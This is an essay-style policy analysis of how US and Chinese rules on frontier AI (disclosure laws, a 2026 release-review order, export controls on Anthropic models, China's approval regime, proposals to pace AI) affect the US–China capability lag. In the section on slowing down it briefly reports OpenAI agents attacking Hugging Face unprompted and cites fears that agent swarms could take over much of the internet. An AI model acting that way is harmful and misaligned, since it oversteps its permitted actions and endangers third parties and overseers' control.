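Rules that start at a certain company size can discourage innovation among companies just below it. Many French labour rules, for example, begin when a company reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) found that the share of companies filing patents drops sharply just below that size. Companies approaching the limit also respond less to new demand, apparently because growing would bring extra costs. The paper estimates that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5%, and that the loss is in incremental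 rather than radical inventions.

An AI developer might likewise try to stay below $500 million in revenue or 10²⁶ FLOP. Staying below the revenue limit makes little sense for a fast-growing company. If its revenue triples every year, it will grow from $450 million to $500 million in about five weeks, and no investor would want it to stop there. Staying below the compute limit is a little more plausible, because a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could trim it slightly. But the leading developers' models will soon be far above the limit.

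The burden is heaviest for a company that has just crossed both thresholds, because it has to produce the same documents as OpenAI with a much smaller budget. If such a company spends $500 million a year on compute, a compliance bill of $10 million would set it back three to five days, and the inflated bill of $100 million would set it back between a month and seven weeks. This burden could help the largest developers at the expense of their smaller American rivals, but it would affect the gap with China only if one of those rivals would otherwise have built the best model.

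## Government power to delay or withhold a model

A release control delays a model, which cuts directly into the lag, while a disclosure law takes up a developer's money and staff time. In June and July 2026, the US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days and restricted OpenAI's newest ones to selected users for 12 days. Disclosure paperwork would set a developer back about a day, even at an inflated cost of $100 million a year.

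### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the order, which directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to write classified tests of hacking ability. These tests determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order asks the developer of such a model to give the government up to 30 days with it before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get access. The public may have to wait longer, since those partners come first. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

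Participation is formally voluntary. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It opens by attributing American leadership partly to the refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

A 30-day review needn't delay a release if the government tests the model while the developer is still testing it. OpenAI gave o3 to safety testers almost four months before the public could use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give a Commerce Department agency early access to major new models. Delays occur when officials start late, find something alarming or want more time. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order left the resources for this testing unclear.

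### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic presumably couldn't check millions of users' nationalities overnight.

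The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which ended the licence requirement for exports of the models, "including deemed export". A deemed export means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so on a strict reading the June order could have covered Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as its customers.

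OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

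### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now licenses models in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that no single step created a licence requirement, but argues that once the government had pulled one company's models, a "request" to the next company carried an implicit threat. He repeated the charge in Lawfare in October. Some conservatives agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order a de facto involuntary preapproval regime from the start.

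A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But the same report cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun choosing which organisations got early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

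Conner is right that the government has this power. The export controls on Anthropic show that it can take a model off the market whether or not the company agrees. It is less clear that every new model now needs permission, because the evidence is mostly two cases from a single month. The White House accord that six companies signed in September suggests otherwise, since it relies on voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

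The administration finished its framework around the start of August and has kept it secret, so outsiders can't settle the question by reading the rules. A nonprofit sued for the documents. The government found 30 records, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, and withheld them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Conner points out in his Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or who has seen it. Outsiders also can't tell how long later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, had to wait.

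Because of that secrecy, developers can't schedule launches around rules they haven't read, and officials can favour one company over another without anyone noticing. Staff at CAISI, now called CAISSI, have informally started reporting to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)), which makes it harder to trust that its model tests and its estimates of China's lag are independent. Conner wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

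The testing could also leak secrets. The Congressional Research Service expects that agencies may ask participating companies about model architecture and training data, and warns that hackers could target the federal systems that hold this information. By the earlier estimate, a leak that gave Chinese developers American algorithms six months sooner would do more harm than the review.

### What a month's delay is worth

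The best American score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If a restriction holds back the best public model by *d* days, the loss in public capability is roughly

$$\text{points lost} = 14 \times \frac{d}{365}$$

| Restriction | Days | ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure paperwork at $100 million a year | About 1 | 0.03–0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners | 12 | 0.5 |
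| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | 19 | 0.7 |
| A full 30-day wait for every model | 30 | 1.2 |
| The 90-day review officials considered | 90 | 3.5 |

At the faster pace of 2026, a 30-day wait would set the public frontier back by 1.6 points. In either case, the measured lag shrinks by up to 30 days if Chinese developers keep their pace. The delay doesn't accumulate from year to year. If every American model comes out 30 days late, the public frontier stays 30 days behind where it would have been until the rule changes.

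A developer loses much less research time if its staff can keep using the model. Theo Bearman of IAPS, a think tank, notes that frontier companies deploy their most capable models internally before release, often long before. They can therefore keep writing code with a withheld model and training its successor. The table shows how the research time lost to a 30-day restriction depends on what the government restricts.

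| What stops for 30 days | Public release | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Release only | 30 days late | Roughly on time |
| Release and use by the developer's own staff | 30 days late | Up to 9–14 days late |
| Release, staff use and training | 30 days late | Up to 30 days late |

The middle row uses the earlier upper limit on how much OpenAI's agents speed up research, a factor of 1.9. Without agents, researchers would need 30 days to do what previously took about 16, a loss of 14 days. If they could fall back on agents like those of March 2026, with a limit of 1.3, they would lose nine days. A pause in training does the most damage because it also delays every later model, but new chips keep arriving, so the developer can make up some of the time by training faster afterwards.

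Withdrawing the two models also cost Anthropic sales. The company had annualised revenue of $19 billion in early 2026, or about $1 billion every 19 days. If the two models brought in only a tenth of that, Anthropic lost about $100 million in 19 days, as much as the inflated estimate for a year of disclosure paperwork. In the meantime, it could use the chips that would have served those customers for research, which would offset part of the loss.

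RANE warns that such restrictions could help Chinese companies win foreign markets. That seems plausible, because businesses outside the United States saw the American government switch off a product they were paying for, and nobody can withdraw a Chinese open-weight model that they have already downloaded.

Withholding a model also keeps it from Chinese developers. American security agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs, and Fable 5's withdrawal left Moonshot 19 fewer days to collect them before K3 came out on 16 July. In the lag formula with 15-fold growth, algorithms account for about 41% of progress. If Chinese developers got all their algorithmic progress from American releases, a 30-day American delay would eventually slow them by 12 days, so the lag would shrink by 18 days instead of 30. This is the best case for the United States, because Chinese developers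 also invent their own methods.

### China's approval system

China has had formal controls on AI releases for longer than the United States. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could shape opinion. In practice that includes general-purpose chatbots. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says this registration process turned into a licensing regime, with a government veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may say. It thinks American pre-release vetting could also become a licensing regime.

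The content rules require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, material that undermines state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical requirements for applying these rules. The company needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set. The second set includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

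Approval times are hard to measure because the public lists of registered services don't show when each company applied. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, five and a half months later. Part of that wait was because regulators were still writing the rules. If every new model had to wait that long, the delay would be enough to explain most of China's lag.

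There are reasons to doubt that China's approval process holds its developers back. The Measures exempt research and any service that isn't open to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model, use it internally and offer it abroad without approval. Moonshot released four major models between November 2025 and July 2026, though that pace isn't proof by itself, because a fixed five-month wait for approval would delay every model without spacing the releases further apart. When Chinese executives explain why they are behind, they cite chips and data, although it would be unwise for them to blame the government.

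The content tests involve a few thousand questions and look cheap for a company of any size compared with its research budget. They have almost nothing to do with the programming and hacking tests on which Chinese models trail. Censorship is therefore a poor explanation for low scores on software benchmarks, though it might make a chatbot less useful to foreign customers.

Pressure to use Chinese chips probably does more harm. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei hardware. The company reportedly could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. Beijing's hold on the H200s in Hong Kong may also add 1.4 to 2.3 months to China's lag, by the earlier estimate, which is longer than a 30-day release review delays American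 developers.

### Slowing down on purpose

Some people think AI is moving too fast and want governments to control its pace. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI that automates AI research. One signer from OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

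Anthropic's chief executive made the fullest case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

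- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. He again rejected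 a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Whether the United States can gain that extra year by acting alone depends on the lag. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world reaches the dangerous level when China does, so the delay can't be longer than the lag. The table shows how many months American developers could give up before Chinese ones drew level. The last column assumes, as before, that Chinese developers get all their new algorithms from American ones. The last row adds five months to an eight-month lag. Five months is the most that Rhodium's strict chip controls would add by 2027, once in full effect.

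| Lag at the start | China keeps its pace | China depends fully on American algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 13 months | 13 months | 22 months |

A one-year slowdown is therefore possible without Chinese cooperation only if the chip controls work very well or Chinese developers depend heavily on American methods. A two-year slowdown would require both and still be slightly too long. This gives Amodei a reason to combine pacing with strict export controls and is also why he wants an agreement with China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a more optimistic case for starting in the United States. It argues that pacing there would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

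Parrack's estimate of how much compute the United States could spare suggests that American developers could slow down considerably and still keep enough in reserve to speed up again if China came close. But they would have to notice in time, which could be hard because estimates of how far China lags differ by several months, even for models that anyone can download.

Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would throw away the American lead. The table supports him if the slowdown is long and one-sided, which is not quite what Amodei proposes. A speed limit on automated research would still hurt the United States, because automation favours the side with more chips. If American developers gave up that advantage while Chinese developers automated freely, China could catch up faster than the table suggests.

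Other critics distrust those calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower race. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leading company does gain if everyone slows down, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. That is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic set the pace, but it does little to show whether the present pace is safe.

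In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) disputes the assumption that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If a few months' lead matters less than Amodei believes, the United States can accept a longer slowdown than the table allows.

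An agreement with China that slowed both countries equally would leave the lag about where it was. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on a proposed pause concludes that American and Chinese participation would both be essential. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Such a deal would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. Amodei credits the White House with establishing a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't let either government check how fast the other is developing AI.
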